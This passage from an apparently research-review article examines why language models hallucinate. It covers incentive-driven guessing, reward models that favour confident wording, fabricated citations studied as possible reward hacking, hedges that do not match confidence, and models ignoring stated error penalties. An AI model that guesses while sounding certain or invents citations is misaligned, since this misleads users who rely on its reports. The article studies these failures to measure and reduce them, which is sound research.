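err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, and N is the number of training examples. The correction for N matters in small collections. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for one million.

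Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. The proof allows for such replies, and a well-calibrated base model would reproduce them about as often as the writers used them. But the writers and the model don't lack the same knowledge. When a writer would have answered a question and the model has never seen the answer, the model imitates the writer by answering anyway and has to guess a detail such as a date.

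### What the proof assumes

The singleton result, as this bound is often called, depends on several conditions.

- The facts are arbitrary. Nothing else in the text helps to predict a birthday, whereas spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn.
- There are many possible wrong answers. For a yes-or-no question, |V|/|E| is 1 and the general formula gives no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions, in which the factor of 2 shrinks to 1 when there are only two options.
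- The model is calibrated, so that δ is small. Pretraining pushes δ towards 0, because if a model could match the training text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, training would make that change.
- The training examples include questions of the same kind that users ask, with correct answers. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic but expect real conditions to produce more errors, not fewer.

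The result does not fully explain why models invent references. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on several web pages, and few titles should be singletons. Models have nonetheless often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. They also discuss errors unrelated to rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens instead of letters, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

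The bound applies to base models, not to finished assistants. A program that answered only from a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would escape the bound because it abstains far more often than the writers of the training text did, which makes its δ large. Post-training can also increase a model's δ, since the training no longer aims only to match text. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterward.

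"Calibration" here means matching the frequencies in the training text. An assistant that declines most questions departs from those frequencies, but it can still state accurate confidence in the answers it gives. The proof therefore doesn't imply that developers must choose between hallucination and honest confidence. It explains why models start guessing, but not why they still guess after post-training.

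### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way popular tests are scored. When "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, guessing can only help a model's score, and developers use these scores to choose models and training methods.

To find out how common such scoring is, they examined ten influential tests, taken mainly from popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including tests of science knowledge (GPQA), mathematics (Omni-MATH) and software repair (SWE-bench). The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing hallucinations might score 5 or 6.

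The survey covers only ten tests, and not all of them concern factual recall. One, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas. A model is unlikely to learn to make up facts, such as birthdays, from that test. Larger collections contain tests that reward declining to answer, though these seldom count towards the headline score.

Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the SimpleQA questions without explaining how the replies would be scored.

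| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but only 21% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, o4-mini scores higher only when a wrong answer loses less than about 0.08 points. Its extra correct answers don't seem to reflect greater knowledge, because GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%) when the prompt told both models to guess.

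### What happens when the reward changes

Developers can also train models with a leaderboard's right-or-wrong scoring by using it as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model tries out replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of different rewards on two small open models. All the training used factual questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real search queries. The table gives the percentage of right, declined and wrong replies on questions held back from training.

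| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / declined / wrong | Qwen 2.5 7B: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, but the prompt invites the model to abstain when unsure | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Imitating correct answers | 40.0 / 0 / 60.0 | 30.1 / 0 / 69.9 |
| Reward of 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0 |
| Reward of 1 for right, 0 for declining, −1 for wrong | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |

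Under the right-or-wrong reward, both models stopped abstaining, as we would expect from the incentive argument. Both became more accurate. Llama gave fewer wrong answers than before, but Qwen, which had declined a third of the questions, gave many more.

Training by imitation also eliminated abstention, without any reward. Every example in that training set was a question followed by its answer, so neither model was trained on examples of declining to answer. A model can therefore stop abstaining because its training examples never show it, even if nobody scores its guesses.

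Penalising errors made the models abstain again, but Qwen gave only about a third as many right answers as it had under the right-or-wrong reward. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty was still worthwhile for both models, raising net scores from 13 to 23 for Llama and from −26 to 7 for Qwen.

Gao and colleagues attribute the excessive caution to how this kind of training works. The algorithm samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions score above average and are reinforced. The model then starts declining questions it could have learned to answer. If every reply in a group is an abstention, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing more from that question. In some runs, the model ended up declining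 every question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) deals with the same kind of collapse.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Developers who want fewer guesses have to do more than penalize errors.

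### Reward models that favour confidence

Open-ended requests often have no answer key. Developers instead ask people which of two replies is better, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores replies higher for sounding sure, the assistant will learn to sound sure.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a bias toward stated confidence in an early generation of open reward models. They made two copies of a reply and added a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had liked or rejected the original reply.

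Assistants that had been through this training showed a matching pattern on multiple-choice questions. They mostly reported confidence near the top of the scale, while their predecessors used a wider range. To test whether the reward model was responsible, Leng and colleagues retrained it to favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. Assistants trained with the corrected version were better calibrated than those trained with the original, and about as accurate. This is fairly good evidence that the reward model affects stated confidence, but weaker evidence that it affects abstention, since the assistants had to answer every question.

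Newer reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reasonably assumes that a hedged wrong answer should score at least as high as the same answer without the hedge. All the reward models it covers significantly favoured the unhedged wrong answer, although a correction applied to the models reduced the bias.

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences also has a benefit: it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its overall effect on hallucination as still debated. After such training, a model could repeat fewer popular myths but state its remaining errors more firmly.

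### Teaching facts the model does not know

Post-training usually includes fine-tuning a model to imitate example replies before any reward is used. The people or models that write these replies may draw on information that the model being trained lacks. A common conjecture is that imitating such replies teaches the model to state facts for which it has no basis.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with PaLM 2, a Google model that is now of historical interest. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in many attempts, and varied the share of unknown facts in the training set. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it did learn them, it got worse at other questions, and a simple formula fitted the results well:

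accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U.

K and U are the shares of the whole training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned to answer. Learning a set of only unknown facts would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Most of this drop came late in training, so stopping early avoided nearly all of it. In the most extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts still answered 96% of the test questions it had known best if training stopped early. If training continued until it had learned the whole set, it answered only 56%.

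In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer open models. In their main experiment, accuracy on well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. Accuracy didn't fall when the training set contained no new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested the conjecture by inventing places with two kinds of name. After learning that a city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities, such as Milan. Learning the same about "Loc_fcfb42" did not have this effect, and even a million facts about such codes did almost no damage. The form of the names should not have mattered if fine-tuning had taught the model a general habit of making things up. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with old ones that the model represents in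 a similar way.

Both experiments count a hallucination when a model gets something wrong that it used to get right, so they measure forgetting. Neither tests whether the model has become less willing to say "I don't know" about things it never knew. Gao and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence on that question, and it supports part of the conjecture, because the model stopped abstaining entirely after imitation. The forgetting may be modest in practice. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 ordinary instructions, its accuracy on known facts ended up only 2.6 points below where it started.

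Reinforcement learning can teach a model falsehoods that it made up itself. When asked to name the highest mountain, a reasoning model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and then give the right answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces the whole text, including the claim about Arizona. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tracked such claims in six open models. After training, the models picked the false claim in a multiple-choice question 4.8 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.2 points for similar claims that training had not reinforced. Whether the model had retracted the claim made almost no difference.

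The probability of abstaining on these claims also fell by an average of 7.2%. This differs from guessing under uncertainty because training has made the falsehood more familiar to the model. But the effect is small, and a model that chooses a claim from a list wouldn't necessarily state it unprompted in conversation.

### How much do incentives explain?

The leading developers all face similar benchmarks, yet their models guess at very different rates. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A pressure that all developers share can't explain that difference, so it must come from how each developer trains its models and which trade-offs it accepts.

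Developers can also ignore the pressure and penalise errors in training, however leaderboards are scored. Some already report scores that penalise wrong guesses. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, includes a net score like the one in AA-Omniscience. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, perhaps because it did better elsewhere.

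None of this refutes the weaker argument that right-or-wrong scoring lowers a cautious model's score without making caution impossible. When Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading models abstain if two of its own answers disagreed, errors fell, but accuracy also fell, by 3 to 13 percentage points. A company competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave out such a check. How often companies have done so depends on internal decisions that neither the proof nor the survey of tests covers.

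Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. Naboulsi tried to separate them by studying invented citations. The study followed three open model families from the base model through each stage of post-training, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions concerned well-known works, some real but obscure ones, and some had no correct citation.

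For obscure works, the estimated share of replies with a made-up citation rose from 5% in base models to 57% in post-trained ones. But base models seldom cited anything, so their low rate doesn't show that they were more careful. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the rate in post-trained models across all questions rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

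Naboulsi predicted that if rewards caused the increase in fabrication, it would be fastest for obscure works, where an honest model has most reason to hold back. This did not happen, even after the study added three more models. Most of the increase also occurred by the end of fine-tuning on example replies, before the stages that use preferences or rewards. Compared with base models, the odds of a fabricated citation were 10 times as high after fine-tuning and 17 times as high after each of the later stages.

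Naboulsi considers rewards a possible but unproven cause, because a model that had simply learned to follow instructions would also supply two citations when asked for two. Proof would require changing the reward during training. Gao and colleagues did that for short factual questions and found that a right-or-wrong reward is enough to eliminate abstention. But their models also stopped abstaining after only being trained to imitate example replies, which fits the early rise in fabricated citations. Developers who change only the scoring could therefore still get a model that guesses, if its example replies always contain an answer.

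## Do a model's hedges match its confidence?

A model that guesses can still be honest if its wording shows which answers are guesses. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that marking guesses this way often serves users better than abstaining. They simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has well-calibrated confidence, but is only moderately good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.71). To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published tests, it would have to withhold about 28%.

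If the model hedges instead, the user still gets those answers, with a warning. But hedges depend on the same imperfect signal, so the model will hedge some right answers and give some wrong ones without a hedge. Yona and colleagues therefore set a more modest goal, which is that a hedge should reflect the model's own confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified.

### Measuring the match

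Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call this faithful response uncertainty. They give each claim in a reply two scores between 0 and 1:

- Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim, judging only from the reply. Another language model estimates this from the wording.
- Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim.

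The faithfulness of the reply is then

1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

taken over all its claims.

Suppose a model answers a question with "The bridge opened in 1931." When asked 20 more times, it gives 1931 ten times and other years ten times, so its confidence is 0.5. The original answer sounds certain, so its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. If readers take "It may have opened in 1931, but I'm not sure" to mean a 50% chance, that answer has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a faithfulness of 1. If all 20 answers had been 1931, the flat statement would score 1 and the hedged one 0.5, so the measure penalises needless hedges as well as missing ones.

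The calculation doesn't use the true date, so a model that gives the same wrong year 20 times without hedging counts as perfectly faithful. The 2026 paper calls such errors "honest mistakes" and says that only better knowledge can remove them.

A plain average of these scores would be too high for models that are usually confident. A model with an average confidence of 0.8 would score 0.8 without ever hedging. The researchers therefore sort answers into ten bands by confidence and give each band equal weight. On this adjusted score, called cMFG, a model that never hedges gets about 0.5.

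### Flat answers by default

The 2024 experiments used five models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 Turbo, all long since replaced. None of them hedged when answering ordinary factual questions, even when asking the same question again produced a conflicting answer. Their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57.

Asking models to hedge helped only in some cases. Gemini Ultra's score rose to 0.70 on questions about obscure subjects, but fell back to 0.53 when the prompt also included worked examples. On real search queries, no model scored above 0.59 with any prompt. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

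*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when models weren't asked to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best prompt for each dataset. The exact wording of the request made little difference. In 2023, UnknownBench had found a similar mismatch: models' answers sounded surer than their own confidence ratings.

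All these scores rely on a language model to judge how decisive a reply sounds. When Liu and colleagues tested the 2024 judging method on hedged answers, its ratings correlated weakly with people's (0.21). Their revised method reached 0.67, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 for short answers. The weak correlation casts some doubt on the 2024 scores for hedged answers, but little on the finding that models didn't hedge by default.

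Commercial chatbots also leave out caveats in everyday use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the replies to 22 questions on five criteria, including communicating uncertainty and giving the same answer over time. Many answers were accurate, but several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information as current.

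Those two criteria resemble the two halves of faithfulness, but Full Fact scores them separately, so the scores alone don't show whether the answers that changed were the ones with caveats. An answer can also change between Sunday and Monday because the chatbot found a new source, so a change is weak evidence of how sure the chatbot was on either day.

### Does "probably" mean the same thing each time?

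A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently, in which case readers could learn what the model means by it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedges consistently, with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's confidence, again measured by repeated answers, over all the sentences containing it.

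They then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the phrase again. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. A reader who learned how much confidence "likely" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one subject could therefore misjudge it by far more on another. The errors were smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.08 and 0.12, but probably in part because its confidence hardly differed from phrase to phrase.

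Most models used different phrases at similar levels of confidence. If a model says "I think" when it would repeat its answer 80% of the time and "possibly" when it would repeat it 75% of the time, the reader learns very little from its choice of phrase.

Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left out those sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. For these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains.

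### Confidence in numbers

A percentage is less ambiguous than "possibly", but models tend to give high percentages. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence on average in the option they chose. They were right more often when they were more confident, but their confidence didn't vary enough with difficulty. On LifeEval, a set of questions with four levels of difficulty, average confidence at the hardest level was 34%, which was still too high. At an easier level, which allowed a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 81%, although the models were right 92% of the time.

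Some models report close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares two recent models on questions they answer by working through evidence, without needing to rely on memory. The table covers only answers in which the models reported at least 90% confidence.

| Model | Evidence | Answers | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
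| Claude Fable 5 | Clean | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Buried | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Clean | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Buried | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol got 21 of its 123 answers on clean evidence wrong, compared with the 2 or so expected if its confidence had been accurate. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean evidence and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. It also spread its answers over more of the scale.

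Small models can be worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. These numbers barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though probes of the models' activations can do so with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that such numbers aren't a valid measurement, so testing their calibration is pointless. It leaves open whether more structured prompts would produce better numbers.

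A model can overstate its certainty more when it gives a number than when it answers in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put one model in situations that should have left it uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it had to pick a number, usually choosing 5, the top of the scale.

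Researchers can correct stated confidence that is too high if it varies from answer to answer. If answers given at 90% turn out to be right 70% of the time, users can read 90% as 70%. Kumaran and colleagues fitted such a correction on one set of questions, and it cut the calibration error of four models' stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. The same correction would help much less with GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading its 98% as 83% would give the right average, but users still couldn't tell which answers to check.

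A model can be far too confident and still rank its answers in a useful order. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Still, it settled three of the eight conjectures (38%) it had rated between 80% and 89%, compared with 5% of those it had rated between 50% and 59%. These are forecasts about proofs, and eight is a small sample, but the model's ranking would have helped someone decide which conjectures to try first.

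The best models' stated confidence now compares well with people's, at least on small tests. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Two models did better than the human tester on multiple-choice questions. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer models weren't always better than older ones.

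### When every answer carries the same caveat

A developer could make a model sound humble by having it add "I may be wrong" to every answer. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A reader who knows this gives each answer odds of 70 to 30. After a caveat, the odds become

odds before × (share of right answers with the caveat / share of wrong answers with the caveat).

If every answer has the caveat, both shares are 1 and the odds stay at 70 to 30. The caveat may correct a reader who thought the model was never wrong, but it can't show them which answers to check.

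Now suppose the model puts the caveat on only 10 of its right answers and 20 of its wrong ones. An answer with the caveat then has a 33% chance of being right, and one without it has an 86% chance (60 of 70). The model is no more accurate than before, but a reader can now catch two-thirds of the errors by checking only the 30 answers with the caveat.

The cMFG score doesn't fully guard against uniform hedging. If a model hedged every claim so that readers gave it a 50% chance of being true, the gap between decisiveness and confidence would average 0.25 across the ten bands, and the model would score 0.75. That is higher than any score in the 2024 experiments, even though the hedges would carry no information. A model can therefore score above 0.5 by hedging more, even if it doesn't hedge the right answers.

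The correlation between a model's decisiveness and its confidence is a useful check, because hedging every answer equally can't produce one. Liu and colleagues calculated it for each model from the model's averages on different datasets. It was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models, so much of the improvement from asking for hedges probably came from more hedging overall.

### Making hedges more faithful

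The MetaFaith method changes only the model's instructions. A strong model, such as GPT-4o, writes a system prompt that describes an assistant keenly aware of its own confidence and gives examples of hedged language. The model being tested then answers under that prompt. This raised average cMFG by as much as 0.30 compared with not asking the model to hedge, and by as much as 0.24 compared with simply asking it to, with little change in accuracy. The largest relative gain was 61%. Twelve other prompting strategies, such as step-by-step instructions and assigned personas, added at most about 0.08. People preferred MetaFaith replies to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

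Much of the gain seems to come from the hedging examples. On questions about obscure subjects, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request, 0.69 with prompts that included hedging examples but no description of self-awareness, and 0.75 with the full method. The other three models followed the same pattern. None scored above 0.75, which a model could also achieve by hedging every answer at 50%. The human preferences suggest that the replies were better than uniform hedging, but the score can't establish this.

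Yona, Geva and Matias also warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, regardless of its confidence. Such hedges might still help readers, since models are less accurate on rare subjects, but the model would also hedge on obscure facts that it reliably gets right.

Methods that try to match a model's confidence to its accuracy don't necessarily make its wording match its confidence. When Liu and colleagues combined two of these methods with a request to hedge, cMFG fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29.

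Another approach is to estimate confidence separately and tell the model which hedge to use. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, did this in a system for questions where the supplied documents may be wrong. The model makes six attempts at writing short notes from its own knowledge. A small trained network then estimates whether each note is true, partly from how many of the six attempts produced it. The system labels the note "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly", and instructs the model to match that wording in its answer.

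The table shows how often the model's statement of its own knowledge was right, according to the hedge it wrote.

| Wording | Qwen3.5 35B: answers | Right | Llama 3.1 8B: answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No hedge word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

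The hedges were informative for both models and also improved the system's final answers. When Pham and Tran labelled every note "I am confident" instead, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell by 7 percentage points for Qwen and 9 for Llama. The model itself was reading the hedges, so this result doesn't show how people read them.

The network has to learn from notes already marked as true or false, and it doesn't transfer well between models. When Pham and Tran applied the network trained on Qwen's notes to Llama's, its calibration error was about 0.10, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 after retraining.

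Qwen also left out any such wording in 67% of its answers, despite the instruction. Those answers were right 59% of the time, far less often than the ones it marked as confident. A reader who took the lack of a hedge as a sign of confidence would trust these answers too much.

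## Do models guess less when told what errors cost?

A developer or user can also tell a model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues want popular tests to do this. They call a question "open rubric" if it includes the scoring rule for errors and abstentions.

Testers have long penalised errors when scoring answers, but usually without telling the model about the penalty. In an open-rubric test, they end each question with a short note explaining the scoring. For a confidence threshold of 75%, they tell the model to abstain if its answer is less than 75% likely to be right, and that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. For a plain accuracy score, they tell it to always give its best guess.

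Kalai and colleagues propose adding these notes to existing tests instead of creating more hallucination tests, because developers care most about headline scores on existing ones.

### Four leading models

In February 2026, researchers tried this on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple check against guessing, in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains.

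In the table, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses points equal to the penalty. The scores at penalties of 3 and 9 come from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which quotes them from the same experiment.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated: alone → with check | Stated penalty of 1: alone → with check | Stated penalty of 3: alone | Stated penalty of 9: alone |
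|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

The check lowered every model's plain accuracy but raised every score under a stated penalty. Most of the incentive to use the check comes from penalising errors rather than from announcing the penalty. When the researchers subtracted a point for each error without telling the models, the check still raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Announcing the penalty mainly helped models working without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

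Telling a model that errors carry no penalty also affects its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right by default, but 46% when the prompt told it never to abstain. The published scores imply that it declined about a third of the questions by default, so its default accuracy understated what it could recall. Its gap behind GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4 when both had to guess.

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the check, all four still scored below 0 at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than nine-tenths at a penalty of 9. A model could score below 0 because it overrates its chance of being right or because it doesn't apply the threshold to its own estimate, and the scores alone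 aren't enough to tell which.

### What following a threshold requires

Moon, an independent researcher, lists three requirements for following a stated threshold: the model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of the probability that its answer is right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. An instruction that mentions abstaining may only make that reply available, so a higher abstention rate doesn't show that the model compared anything with the threshold.

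Moon tested this on four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each was tested at three successive stages of post-training, for a total of 12 versions. Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Moon used the wording from Kalai and colleagues, and on 500 of the questions also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate on those 500.

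| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more often.

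The models also made inconsistent decisions on individual questions. A model whose beliefs stay the same shouldn't decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a stricter one. Without the extra line, no fixed beliefs could explain the models' decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the figure reached 40% for the released version of OLMo 3. The stated threshold might change what a model believes, so a reversal doesn't prove that the model ignored the rule.

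With the line in place, the models already declined 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, possibly because they rated nearly all their answers less than 50% likely to be right. That left little room for an increase. But lack of room can't explain the results for four other open models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the same line and also increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

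### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold only because it doesn't know how likely its answer is to be right. Moon tested this by supplying the probability. On 50 questions, the prompt gave the model its own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct (for example, 70%), and the scoring rule. The model then had to give that answer or abstain. At 70%, it should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when the threshold is 90%.

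Moon measured how much the choice changed between thresholds when it should have changed, and subtracted how much it changed when it should have stayed the same. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

This measure is strict, because a model that became more willing to answer only gradually could score as low as 0.22 even if its switching points were in the right places. But the switching points were also wrong. The released OLMo 3 became more likely to answer than abstain at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 50%, and at 68% when the threshold was 90%, a shift of 13 percentage points when it should have been 40. Tulu 3's switching point moved in the wrong direction.

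Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own estimate, P(True), as to the probability they were given. When Moon removed the question and the answer, leaving only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.18, and the three versions of Tulu 3 scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Some of these models can therefore partly apply the rule when given only numbers, but hardly use it when their own answer is included.

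Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with their own answers present. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only about 3 points. Although they could use a supplied probability, they didn't apply the threshold to their own estimates.

### Stating the penalty without the threshold

Commercial models can also ignore a stated penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, using a method called RiskEval. They told the models that a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, up to 100. They didn't state how confident a model should be before answering, so it had to work out that a penalty of 100 requires about 99% confidence.

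The models' abstention rate and reported confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use this confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. However, both versions of the prompt also asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged it to answer.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, the models' decisions to answer or abstain were often inconsistent with their stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more for a wrong answer, only 12% to 62% of decisions were the best choice given that confidence. Every model's score improved when Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence afterwards. On a scale where always abstaining scores 0, GPT-5 mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and GPT-5 nano from −0.69 to just below 0.

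Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't use it. That is only part of the problem on this test, because all ten models still scored below 0 after the correction. One of them, a Qwen3 reasoning model, reported 94% confidence on average, with a calibration error of 0.82. Even a perfect decision rule will accept too many wrong answers if it relies on confidence that inaccurate.

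### Applying the threshold outside the model

Moon added the missing step of correcting the confidence before applying the threshold. Each model first answered every question, with instructions never to abstain. Moon then measured the model's P(True) for each answer and used questions with known answers to convert it into a realistic probability. A program gave the user the answer only if this probability was above the threshold. With this method, coverage can't rise as the threshold rises, but the score can still be poor.

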